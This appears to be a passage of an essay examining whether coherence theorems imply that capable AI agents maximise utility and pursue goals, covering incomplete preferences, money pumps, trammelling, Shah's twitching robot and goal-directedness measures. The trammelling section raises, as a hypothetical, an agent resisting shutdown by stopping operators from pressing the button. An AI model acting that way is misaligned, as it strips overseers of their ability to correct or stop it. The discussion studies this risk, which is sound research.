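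But the agent's preferences don't require this loss. The coffee drinker who broke transitivity strictly preferred the choice that cost her a cent, whereas this agent can keep the egg at node 1 or the album at node 2 without acting against any preference. The pump therefore counts against gaps only if permitting a loss, without requiring it, is enough to make preferences faulty.

### Remembering what one turned down

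Thornley answers that the agent can adopt a policy of never choosing an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. At node 2, the agent has turned down $A$, so it refuses $A^-$ and keeps the album.

Thornley argues that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. If the policy sometimes required that, it would be a poor solution. Thornley's proof uses a small decision tree, but the same idea works for any finite number of options.

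An option is open if the agent has not turned down anything it strictly prefers to that option. Every option is open at the start. Suppose the agent reaches a node where at least one available option is open. Let $Z$ be an open option to which the agent strictly prefers no other open option. Such an option must exist because transitive strict preferences over finitely many options can't form a cycle.

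If an option $Y$ is not open, the agent has turned down some $X$ with $X \succ Y$. If $Y \succ Z$ as well, then $X \succ Z$ by transitivity, so $Z$ is not open either, which contradicts our assumption. The agent therefore doesn't strictly prefer any available option to $Z$, and it can head for $Z$ without acting against any preference. Whatever it turns down on the way was available at this node, so it doesn't strictly prefer any of that to $Z$, and $Z$ is still open at the next node. The same reasoning applies at every node until the agent gets $Z$.

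The policy is a modest form of resolute choice. It breaks Gustafsson's principle of decision-tree separability, because whether the agent may take $A^-$ depends on an egg that it can no longer keep. Someone who finds that principle compelling can still conclude that gaps are irrational, but it is much harder to conclude that capable machines won't have them. To follow the policy, a machine needs only a record of what it has turned down, and doing so never requires it to pass up an option it prefers.

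### Plans that involve chance

Thornley's proof assumes that the agent knows what each choice will lead to. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) extends the result to uncertain outcomes. It uses a choice rule that refines one from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015).

Bradley argues that rationality doesn't require completeness and therefore doesn't require transitivity. He keeps a weaker condition, Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle of weak preferences that includes a strict one. Suppose an agent prefers $A$ to $C$, is indifferent between $C$ and $B$, and doesn't rank $A$ against $B$. Its preferences are not transitive, but they contain no forbidden cycle.

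Bradley's rule, strong maximality, first eliminates every option that the agent considers worse than another, then every option that the agent considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. In this example, the rule eliminates $C$ because $A$ is better, then $B$ because it is exactly as good as $C$, leaving only $A$.

Strong maximality doesn't prevent the loss in the egg example if the agent applies it afresh at each node. At node 2, only $B$ and $A^-$ remain, and the rule permits both. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, therefore looks back as well. It permits a plan at a node if and only if:

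- the plan is strongly maximal among those available at that node;
- no other such plan was more choiceworthy at an earlier node.

At node 1, ending with $B$ was acceptable but ending with $A^-$ was not, because $A$ was available. The second condition therefore excludes $A^-$ at node 2. This condition only breaks ties between plans that the first condition already allows, so an agent following the rule never has to act against its preferences.

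Petersen proves four main results about agents that follow this rule:

| Result | How the agent chooses | Chance events? | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 2 | Reconsiders its plans at each node | No | None |
| Proposition 3 | Reconsiders its plans at each node | Yes | Material planning, stable preferences, plan-independent probabilities |
| Proposition 5 | Backward induction | No | None |
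| Proposition 6 | Backward induction | Yes | Material planning, stable preferences |

Propositions 2, 3, 5 and 6 all concern agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences. By Propositions 2, 3 and 6, a plan the agent finds acceptable now will still be acceptable later if it remains available, and any plan it finds acceptable later was acceptable before. By Proposition 5, the agent reaches an outcome that was strongly maximal at the start. Such an agent neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain that it could foresee.

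Material planning means that a plan specifies what to do after each possible chance event, and that the agent values the plan by averaging over those events. Preferences are stable if the agent's ranking of plans doesn't change just because it has moved through the tree. Probabilities are plan-independent if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This last assumption fails if, for example, someone predicts the agent's later choice and uses the prediction to decide which options to offer. Proposition 6 covers such cases.

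Proposition 4 shows that backward induction with ordinary strong maximality is not enough. Suppose an agent with the preferences above can take $A$ immediately or go on to a choice between $B$ and $C$. It is indifferent between $B$ and $C$, so it might choose $B$ if it got there. It has no preference between $A$ and $B$, so it might go on and end up with $B$. But if it had considered all three options together, strong maximality would have permitted only $A$. The reason for rejecting $B$ is $C$, which the agent leaves out when it compares only $A$ and $B$.

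Petersen's results don't show that training would produce an agent that follows the rule. But we can still reject the coherence argument's first premise, as it applies to completeness, if agents with gaps in their preferences have a workable way to avoid dominated strategies, and Petersen describes one.

### Would a committee make a deal?

Wentworth later abandoned his view of the committee. Nate Soares, another AI researcher, had convinced him that its members would make contracts with each other and so become a single utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, make the argument with two people, John and David, who share a pizza and have these utilities:

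| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David swap their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't agree about anchovy. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and a 50% chance that they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. Before they find out which, they can agree on a policy:

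| Policy | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Make neither swap | 2 | 1.5 |
| Make either swap | 2.5 | 2 |
| Swap only mushroom for anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Swap only anchovy for pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

If both give up their vetoes, each gains 0.5. They are as likely as before to eat anchovy, but they get pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time.

The deal needs adjusting if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose the chance of the anchovy offer is 25% and the chance of the pepperoni offer is 75%. David can agree to give up his veto with a probability of one third. The chance of anchovy remains 75%, and the 25% chance of mushroom becomes a 25% chance of pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell argue that some randomised contract of this kind is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. They infer that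 such preferences are unstable, and that an agent which avoids dominated strategies will end up maximising utility.

They present this as an intuitive argument and list several weaknesses. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they also thought ahead when trading, they might accept a pizza they dislike in order to swap it for a better one, and the disliked pizza's value to them would change as the time left for trading ran out. If they disagreed about which offers were likely, they might not find a contract that both wanted.

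I think there is a more basic problem, which the report's terms make visible.

The loss that Wentworth and Lorell describe comes from the vetoes, which leave the pair with whatever pizza they already have. An agent can avoid this loss by comparing whole policies and preferring one to another only when both utility functions agree. It then rejects making neither swap, because making either swap is better on both functions. It has no preference among the three remaining policies, so its preferences still have gaps.

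### Do the gaps close over time?

Once the agent settles on one of those three policies, however, it may behave like an agent with complete preferences. The worry that its choices will gradually fill in the gaps in its preferences this way is called trammelling.

The question matters most for a proposal to keep agents from resisting shutdown. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, suggests training agents to have incomplete preferences, an idea that researchers have since tested on small agents. The agent would not rank outcomes in which it shuts down at different times against each other, so it would have no reason to give anything up to hasten or delay shutdown. It would still have ordinary preferences between outcomes with the same shutdown time, so it could do useful work. If it came to rank outcomes with different shutdown times, it might start to resist shutdown.

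Petersen replies that we should distinguish between what an agent's preferences permit, what they require and what it actually does. If a mule can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, its preferences permit it to choose either. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its preferences didn't require that choice, and it might go to the water next time.

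Wentworth objected in a comment on Petersen's post that behaviour is what matters for shutdown. Wentworth's concern was that an agent with gaps in its preferences might arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, then stop its operators from pressing it. Petersen agreed that gaps alone don't make an agent easy to shut down, and said that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements to deal with this. Petersen's theorems show that an agent can keep its gaps without wasting anything, but they don't show that the gaps make it safer.

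Trammelling can also happen when an agent discovers options that it hadn't considered. Petersen proves that the agent's choices remain as open as before if it only discovers new routes to outcomes it already knew about. But discovering new outcomes can restrict its choices. Suppose the agent chooses the album over the egg, then learns that it can swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. It will reliably refuse because it has already turned down the egg, even though it has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar.

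Petersen shows that this has a limit. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two in different classes. Then the choice between the best options of each class remains open, however many discoveries the agent makes. The rule never excludes the best option in a class, because nothing in that class is better and the agent can't rank it against options in other classes.

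Many gaps don't fit this description. Someone who can't rank the egg against the album might well prefer the egg with ten million dollars to either. The options then don't divide into separate classes, so Petersen's limit doesn't apply. Thornley's shutdown times fit better, because the agent is supposed to have a gap between different times however good the rest of the outcome is. Petersen's limit also doesn't cover cases that combine new discoveries with chance events.

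Some defenders of the coherence argument reply instead that anyone who can build a capable agent with gaps can build an equally capable one without them, and that it will often be simpler. This seems right. If an agent with gaps has finitely many utility functions, a second agent that maximises their average will respect all of the first agent's strict preferences, without needing to remember what it turned down. But this doesn't show that an agent with gaps will turn into one without them. If neither agent wastes anything, avoiding waste gives neither a reason to change. A designer or a training process might favour the simpler agent, but that depends on how people build machines, and the coherence argument doesn't establish it.

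### Mira's marbles and matchsticks

Agents who can't rank every pair of options face a further difficulty when outcomes depend on chance. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2024) imagines Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks for different reasons. She would give up a matchstick for a hundred marbles, but she can't decide whether to give up two marbles for four matchsticks, and a fifth matchstick wouldn't settle it. She feels the same about giving up two matchsticks for four marbles. Over small amounts, each extra marble or matchstick is worth as much to her as the last, and she neither seeks nor avoids risk.

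Someone offers her a coin toss. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. On average she gains one of each, which she would like. But she doesn't prefer either prize to what she has now, so it is hard to see why she should prefer a toss between them. Lederman calls the principle behind this doubt negative dominance. Under this principle, someone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second.

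Independence supports the toss. Write $(x, y)$ for gaining $x$ matchsticks and $y$ marbles.

1. Mira is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks, and likewise for marbles. By independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a roll of a four-sided die with the prizes $(4,0)$, $(-4,0)$, $(0,4)$ and $(0,-4)$.
2. Now add four marbles to the second prize and four matchsticks to the last. The prizes become $(4,0)$, $(-4,4)$, $(0,4)$ and $(4,-4)$, and she prefers this roll to what she has.
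3. Two of these prizes, $(4,0)$ and $(4,-4)$, differ only in marbles, so an even chance of each is worth $(4,-2)$ to her. An even chance of $(-4,4)$ and $(0,4)$ is worth $(-2,4)$. By independence, the improved roll is exactly as good as the coin toss.

Mira should therefore prefer the coin toss to what she has, which contradicts negative dominance. Using a set of utility functions leads to the same conclusion. Suppose one function counts each marble three times as much as each matchstick, and the other does the reverse. The prize $(4,-2)$ scores $-2$ on the first and 10 on the second, and $(-2,4)$ scores 10 and $-2$, so neither prize beats keeping what she has on both functions. But the coin toss averages 4 on both.

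One could reject negative dominance, or take the puzzle as evidence that rational preferences must be complete, since the conflict doesn't arise for complete preferences. Lederman explores giving up independence instead, and proves (2023) that a theory with gaps, negative dominance and only a weaker form of independence is consistent.

This could leave an agent worse off if it considers each gamble separately and keeps what it has whenever it lacks a preference. Suppose someone with Mira's tastes and a much larger collection could play the game 100 times. Playing every time would leave them with more marbles and more matchsticks as long as the coin landed heads between 34 and 66 times, which has a probability of about 99.9%. They can prefer the whole series without violating negative dominance, because many of its possible results are better than what they have. As with the pizza, the agent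 can avoid the loss by comparing whole plans.

The pizza deal involves a similar conflict, between two principles that Francis and Gustafsson discuss in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Under the first, one must prefer a gamble that offers preferred outcomes with the same chances. This favours the deal, which replaces a chance of mushroom with an equal chance of pepperoni. Under the second, one need not disprefer a gamble that is guaranteed not to result in an outcome one disprefers. This permits keeping the vetoes, because the pair can't rank mushroom against anchovy or anchovy against pepperoni.

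Representing an agent by a set of utility functions implies independence, so if Lederman's alternative to independence is right, some agents with gaps in their preferences cannot be represented this way. Petersen's results about chance events would not cover these agents, because those results assume that an agent values a plan by its expected score on each function.

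## Does having a utility function make an agent goal-directed?

Omohundro gave his chess-playing robot a goal in the ordinary sense. An agent with the goal of winning games will pursue that result from many starting points, work around obstacles and collect whatever helps. Expected utility theory doesn't require a utility function to describe a goal of this kind.

### A utility function for any behaviour

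The AI researcher Rohin Shah based his objection in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* on this gap. His example is a robot that just twitches. Suppose it twitches left or right once a second for three seconds, so that eight histories are possible, and it goes left, right, right. A utility function can assign 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven. Each twitch was then the only one that could still lead to a utility of 1, so the robot maximised expected utility.

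The same trick works when chance events intervene. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, a rule that assigns an action to every history the agent might find itself in, and set

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ prescribes,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ gets a utility of 1 whatever happens, and no other policy can do better. If the agent picks its twitches at random, we can instead give every history the same utility, which makes random choice as good as any other policy.

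The construction can fail if utility accumulates over time. An agent that earns a point for each second it obeys the policy might score higher by disobeying once, if obeying would lead to its destruction and so stop it from earning more points. Awarding no points after the first act of disobedience fixes this.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern left open what counts as an outcome, so none of this conflicts with their theorem. But it does mean that we can't infer that a machine will pursue goals in a way that threatens people just because it maximises expected utility. If somebody switched the twitching robot off after three seconds, the only history with a utility of 1 would include the robot being switched off, and any history in which it resisted would have a utility of 0.

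Shah argues that coherence alone gives no reason to expect capable machines to have goals, and he wants people who expect this to give their actual reasons. He doesn't claim that such machines will lack goals, and he has said that his argument alone shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of whether people will build machines with goals.

Bales extends the objection to beliefs. Calculating expected utility takes both probabilities and utilities, and if we can choose both freely, we can fit any behaviour. Suppose an agent trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for the apple, paying a penny each time. The agent may have got what it wanted, even though it looks as exploitable as the coffee drinker with cyclic preferences. It may have valued a banana above an apple at the first trade, a carrot above a banana at the second, and an apple above a carrot at the third.

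Knowing an agent's utilities isn't enough to predict its behaviour if it could believe anything. Suppose a chess robot's utility is the number of games it wins, and it gives away its queen in every game. We can still call it an expected-utility maximiser by supposing it believes that losing a queen wins games. Bales therefore thinks that a useful prediction needs limits on both the utilities and the beliefs, for example by requiring the agent's probabilities to roughly track the evidence.

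Redescribing the outcomes is sometimes legitimate. Katja Grace (2021) observes in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't been money-pumped by the airline. They are back where they started with less money, but they wanted to spend some time in Paris and then come home. Any rule that excludes the twitching robot's utility function must still allow the traveller's.

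### Would more choices help?

A single history is weak evidence about what an agent wants. Wentworth objected to Shah that the construction works less well if we specify everything a system would have done in situations that didn't arise, which we can often find out in practice. Shah agreed that the claim about utility maximisation then has content, but he asked how this would help someone arguing about a machine that nobody has built, knowing only that it will be intelligent.

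Even the extra choices can't rule out a utility function when the outcomes are whole histories. The policy $\pi$ above already covers every situation the agent could meet, and a utility function still fits it. Different paths never lead to the same history, so a choice on one path can't conflict with a choice on another. An agent that prefers Rome to the seaside, the seaside to home and home to Rome contradicts itself only because the week in Rome is the same outcome both times. An agent's choices can contradict each other only if we restrict what its utility may depend on.

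### Valuing only the final state

Wentworth and Lorell do this in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, using a deterministic Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent takes an action, which together with the current state of the world determines the next state. The agent's choice can depend on the state and the time. Value depends only on the state at a final time $T$.

A robot is in a building with three rooms, $A$, $B$ and $C$, and can get from any room to any other in one step. Its policy is to stay where it is. If it starts in $A$, it ends in $A$ although it could have ended in $B$, so if the policy is optimal, $V(A) \ge V(B)$, where $V$ is the value of ending in a room. The same reasoning starting from $B$ gives $V(B) \ge V(A)$, so $A$ and $B$ have equal value. The same goes for $C$, so the policy is optimal only if the robot is indifferent to where it ends up.

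The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of being in state $s$ at time $t$ is the best value the agent can reach from there:

$$V_t(s) = \max_{s' \text{ reachable from } s} V_{t+1}(s').$$

An optimal policy moves to a state with the highest $V_{t+1}$. If it ends in final state $f$ from a position where it could have ended in $g$, then $V(f) \ge V(g)$, which is a revealed preference for $f$ over $g$. The theorem is that if these preferences conflict across all the final states, so that a chain of one or more inequalities leads from each final state to every other and back, the policy is optimal only when all the values are equal. Otherwise, some unequal set of values also makes it optimal.

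So some behaviours fit no interesting utility function over final states, although every behaviour fits some utility function over histories. The proof also doesn't need a trader or a money pump, which answers the complaint that nobody will bother to exploit an agent's preferences. A robot that dithers between rooms can miss a better room even with no adversary around.

But in this example the theorem excludes very little. Only the rule for the last step matters, and with three rooms there are $3^3 = 27$ such rules, each specifying where to go from each room. The values must be equal only if the robot can end up in any of the three rooms, depending on where it starts the last step, which is true of 6 rules. Under any other rule, there is at least one room the robot never ends up in, and we can give that room a value of 0 and the rest a value of 1. This is Shah's construction, with rooms in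 place of histories. With ten rooms, the values must be equal for only $10!/10^{10}$ of the rules, or about 0.04%, so a robot whose moves we picked at random would nearly always pass.

The more common objection is that the theorem assumes the goal it was supposed to derive. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the result depends on giving no value to earlier states, because if earlier states can be given any rewards, every policy is optimal for some choice of rewards. They reply that coherence was always about utility over some specific thing, and that it is a nontrivial claim when an agent is steering something far in the future. Shah agrees that if we assume an agent cares about something reasonably simple, we can derive what follows mathematically, but he thinks we have then assumed the goal ourselves.

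In practice, the theorem is more useful for testing a particular machine, once we have decided which final states to look at, than for predicting what goals an unbuilt one will have. It also leaves out uncertainty. If the agent can't see which state it is in, it may act now to store information for later, and the backward calculation above no longer works.

### Preferring simple utility functions

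The utility function for the twitching robot is very detailed because it has to list the twitches. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* builds on this point by defining a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by modelling it as an expected-utility maximiser. The robot is not goal-directed by this definition, because a program can predict it by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch, and picks the one whose consequences score 1 would be longer and predict nothing extra. The choice of programming language affects this comparison of lengths only by a fixed amount.

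He also gives a version based on convenience. We could predict a chess program by working through its source code on paper, but it is much quicker to ask what we would do if we were trying to win. Shah replied that this version covers too many things. Many people's best model of their laptop is that it is trying to do something, but they needn't worry about it taking over the world. This objection applies to the convenience version because that version depends on what the observer knows. It applies much less to the version based on program length.

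Another commenter raised a different drawback of the shortest-program version. To find out whether that version applies to a proposed machine, we would have to work out how the machine behaves and compare its behaviour with that of many possible maximisers. By then we could probably answer our original question directly, such as whether the machine will deceive us.

Abram Demski, another AI researcher, framed the idea using a simplicity prior, the starting assumption that simpler explanations are more probable. We can apply this prior either to policies or to utility functions and beliefs, and the predictions differ. For example, good chess is a complicated policy with a simple utility function, while the reverse is true of twitching. Demski took the real claim about capable machines to be that simple utility functions, not merely simple policies, will explain their behaviour.

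That claim is substantive and could be false. Demski conceded that the usual coherence arguments don't support it, though he thought someone might be able to modify them so that they do. Richard Ngo, who was arguing with him, pointed out that many people follow rules such as never lying, which are easy to state but very complicated to express as a utility function. Demski replied that we should describe some agents by simple policies and others by simple goals.

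The physical limits on machines don't imply that they have goals either. A machine that receives one bit of input per second has $2^{300}$ possible input sequences after five minutes, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can build one that looks up an arbitrary response to each. The behaviour of real machines therefore has to be compressible in some way, but the twitching robot's behaviour is very compressible too.

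### A pressure towards having goals

Grace accepts that coherence is logically compatible with any behaviour, and argues that it still makes some behaviours more likely. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Shah's construction shows that coherence never reduces the probability of a behaviour to zero. This is compatible with its changing the probabilities a great deal.
2. Whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has. An observer's ability to invent a utility function that fits its behaviour doesn't settle this.
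3. An agent whose actual preferences conflict has a reason to change them, if it can notice the conflict. Its makers have a similar reason, and more coherent competitors may have an advantage over it.
4. The changed agent will usually resemble the old one, with less conflict and less waste.
5. An agent that wastes less pushes harder towards the outcomes it favours, so on average it becomes more goal-directed.

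She illustrates the second and third steps with an assistant bot that buys its owner a gym membership. It offers $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for a membership that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. It is now paying $6 for less than it could have had for $5. We could say that the bot likes agreeing to things. But if it really has preferences about gyms and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then it is giving money away by its own standards and has a reason to stop.

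Grace uses two parked cars to illustrate how preferences can be real without showing in behaviour. The couple in the first car are happy sitting there. In the second car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

The fourth step is about where such changes lead. An agent might be indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. Grace thinks it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to come to care strongly about one exact sequence of trades. For the fifth step, she uses the analogy of a company that goes through three chief executives with different plans and spends much of its effort introducing policies and then scrapping them.

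The ball example is weaker than it looks, because a range of acceptable prices is a preferential gap. Petersen's rule lets an agent keep its gaps without following a dominated strategy, so waste alone needn't push the price to twelve. The pressure Grace describes is stronger when preferences are cyclic or contradict each other, as the bot's do.

Ngo objected that Grace hasn't explained what the internal preferences are. In a footnote, she suggests that something may count as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances. This describes behaviour, so Shah's construction threatens it again. Ngo compared utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. We could prove theorems about health points, and they are obviously related to health, but a doctor who tried to design the artificial liver with the most health points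 would be confused. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that a theory of health points would be a great advance if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo accepted that use, but thought that people reasoning about how to design advanced machines were making the same mistake as the doctor designing the liver.

Shah replied that Grace had misunderstood him. He agreed that if an agent already cares about things, coherence may well make it pursue them more consistently. But he doubted that an agent must care about things just because it is intelligent. He thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program that answers questions from a store of knowledge, wouldn't care about anything, and he was unsure about the language model GPT-3.

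Grace answered by distinguishing agents that weakly have goals from agents that strongly have them. She had meant coherence to explain only why an agent with flickering, conflicting urges is liable to become one that pursues some of them systematically. The two largely agreed on this. She thinks the pressure to change in this way probably vanishes for a system with no goals at all, and that nobody knows how strong it is for other systems. Humans still violate the independence axiom in Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure can't be overwhelming. After the exchange, Grace wrote AI Impacts' summary page, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, which grants that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

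### Measuring goal-directedness

If goal-directedness comes in degrees, it would help to measure it. Levine notes that mathematicians still lack definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to do this for AI systems in general. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) is one partial attempt, and it doesn't count everything as an agent. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much a utility function improves our predictions over random guessing.

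Take a mouse in a corridor with cheese to its left or right, each with probability one half. It can smell where the cheese is, and it moves one way or the other. To predict the mouse from a utility function $U$ without assuming that it is any good at maximising $U$, we use a family of policies with different levels of skill:

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta U(d,s)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta U(d',s)}}.$$

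Here $s$ is the situation, $d$ is the decision, and $U(d,s)$ is the expected utility of making that decision in that situation. At $\beta = 0$ the policy is random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best option more reliably. Each policy in the family is the most random one that achieves its level of expected utility, so it assumes nothing else about the mouse. For a single decision with $n$ options, the measure is

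$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

Let $U$ be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and suppose the mouse goes the right way 80% of the time. The best predictor also gives the right way a probability of 0.8, which happens at $\beta = \log 2$. Its average log-probability is $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$. Random guessing scores $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. The same calculation gives these results for other mice:

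| What the mouse does | Goal-directedness with respect to cheese |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0 |
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 0 |

The mouse that always goes left resembles the twitching robot. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but knowing about the cheese doesn't help to predict it, so the mouse scores 0. If we let utility depend on the direction of movement, it would score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. They avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards variables that exclude the actions, much as Wentworth and Lorell restrict value to the final state. The mouse that avoids cheese scores as highly as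 the one that seeks it because the measure depends on how unlikely an outcome is to be an accident, whether the outcome is good or bad.

Multiplying the utilities by a constant or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score, which is desirable because a utility scale is arbitrary. When there are several decisions, the method adds up the improvement over all of them, so longer tasks allow higher scores. A system scores 0 for any utility function whose value it can't affect.

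In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score fell towards 0 as they made an agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area from one square to four. The agent still acted optimally, but success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it. When they searched over utility functions instead of fixing one, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and a narrower goal explained that behaviour better.

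Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a different measure. They divide the probability of getting a policy by picking a reward function at random and acting near-optimally for it by the probability of getting that policy by picking one at random. In a one-step version of the three-room building, with random rewards for the final room, always going to $A$ has a probability of 1/3 by the first method and 1/27 by the second, a ratio of 9. Staying put has a ratio of 0. Going to $A$ from two rooms and to $B$ from the third, which the toy theorem allows, also has a ratio of 0.

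Both measures depend on what the investigator decides to look at. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system can score low because nobody measured the variable it was steering, and that the score can change when its surroundings change. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes from such problems that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour in the corridor fits all three. If there is a second mouse, each one's best move may depend on its guess about the other, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

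Their examples do show that no single number describes how goal-directed a system is. But two investigators who agree on the variable and the environment will get the same score for a system such as the mouse. Someone worried about shutdown already knows to choose the off switch as the variable. They can vary whether a machine's actions affect the switch, and see whether a utility function that depends on the switch predicts what the machine does.

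## Must an agent with several goals trade them off at consistent rates?

An agent with several goals often has to give up some of one to get more of another. Yudkowsky argues that if such an agent wastes nothing, it must make these trades at consistent rates. His argument doesn't depend on a trader or money pump, and the mathematics behind it is stronger than most of what people call coherence theorems.

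### One price per life

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes Robert, a hospital administrator who divides a fixed budget among many ways of saving lives. He doesn't care about money for its own sake, and he counts every life equally. Suppose one department spends $200,000 for each life it saves, and another could save additional lives for $50,000 each. Moving $200,000 from the first to the second costs one life and saves four. Robert can save more lives with the same budget until no such transfer is left, which happens when the last life saved costs about the same in every department. We can then describe him as putting a single price on a life, because he funds whatever saves lives for less than that and refuses whatever costs more.

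Robert needn't have this price in mind. He could think it wrong to put a price on a life and just move money around until he can't save anyone else. More than one price may also fit his choices. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has no options in between, $510,000 and $590,000 describe him equally well. The price reflects what else the budget could buy, so it would usually rise if he had more money and could afford less efficient treatments.

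When options are indivisible, a single price per life is exact only if they are small compared with the budget. Suppose Robert has $4 million left and can save 8 lives with it. Another option would save 15 lives for $5 million, which is cheaper per life, but he can't afford it.

Robert might also value some lives more than others. Suppose he lets 8 old patients die to save 2 children, then twice lets 1 child die to save 2 old patients. In total, he has lost 4 old patients and saved no extra children. He would have avoided this by valuing a child at the same number of old patients each time, whatever that number was.

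### How efficiency implies weights

Suppose a hospital can save any combination of $x$ children and $y$ adults with $x^2 + y^2 \le 100^2$. The result (60, 80) is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, meaning no attainable result is better for one group without being worse for the other. The line $3x + 4y = 500$ touches the edge of the attainable set at (60, 80), and every other attainable result lies below it. A hospital that chooses (60, 80) therefore acts as if it were maximising $3x + 4y$, with each child given three quarters of the weight of an adult.

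The supporting hyperplane theorem guarantees a line like this, or a flat surface if there are more than two goals, at every efficient point of a convex set. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Let $K$ be the convex set of attainable scores on $k$ goals, and let $x^*$ be an efficient point in it. The set $Q$ of points that beat $x^*$ on every goal is also convex and has no point in common with $K$. A flat surface can always separate two such sets, so there are weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, not all zero, such that

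$$\sum_i w_i x_i \le \sum_i w_i y_i \quad \text{for every } x \in K \text{ and } y \in Q.$$

None of the weights is negative. If a goal had a negative weight, we could make the right-hand side as low as we liked by choosing a point in $Q$ with a very high score on that goal. Since $Q$ also contains points arbitrarily close to $x^*$, no point in $K$ has a higher weighted sum than $x^*$.

This gives the hospital consistent rates within one problem, but the rates may change from one problem to another. Suppose the hospital always maximises the product $xy$. In the problem above, it saves about 71 children and 71 adults, as if the two counted equally. If it could instead save any combination with $x + 2y \le 100$, it would save 50 children and 25 adults, as if an adult counted for twice as much as a child. In both problems, it could not save more of one group without saving fewer of the other,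 yet no fixed pair of weights leads to both choices.

Nash bargaining is a rule that maximises the product of two parties' gains. In a comment on Demski's essay *Complete Class*, a reader objected that one can rationalise the rule's result as maximising a weighted sum, but that the rule doesn't produce it that way. Demski basically agreed.

Changing the rates does waste lives if the results are added together. If the hospital faces both problems in the same year and cares about the yearly totals, it can save one fewer child in the first problem to save about one more adult, then save one fewer adult in the second to save two more children. In total, it saves one more child and about the same number of adults. An agent therefore needs the same rates across all the problems that contribute to the same totals, but not across problems when it will face only one of them.

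### Possible worlds instead of goals

Yudkowsky thinks the real argument for expected utility is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Its proof is the argument above, except that we score a policy on how well it does in each world the agent might be in, instead of scoring a result on each goal. We divide the weights by their total so that they add up to 1 and we can read them as probabilities. If there are finitely many worlds, observations and actions, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the worlds.

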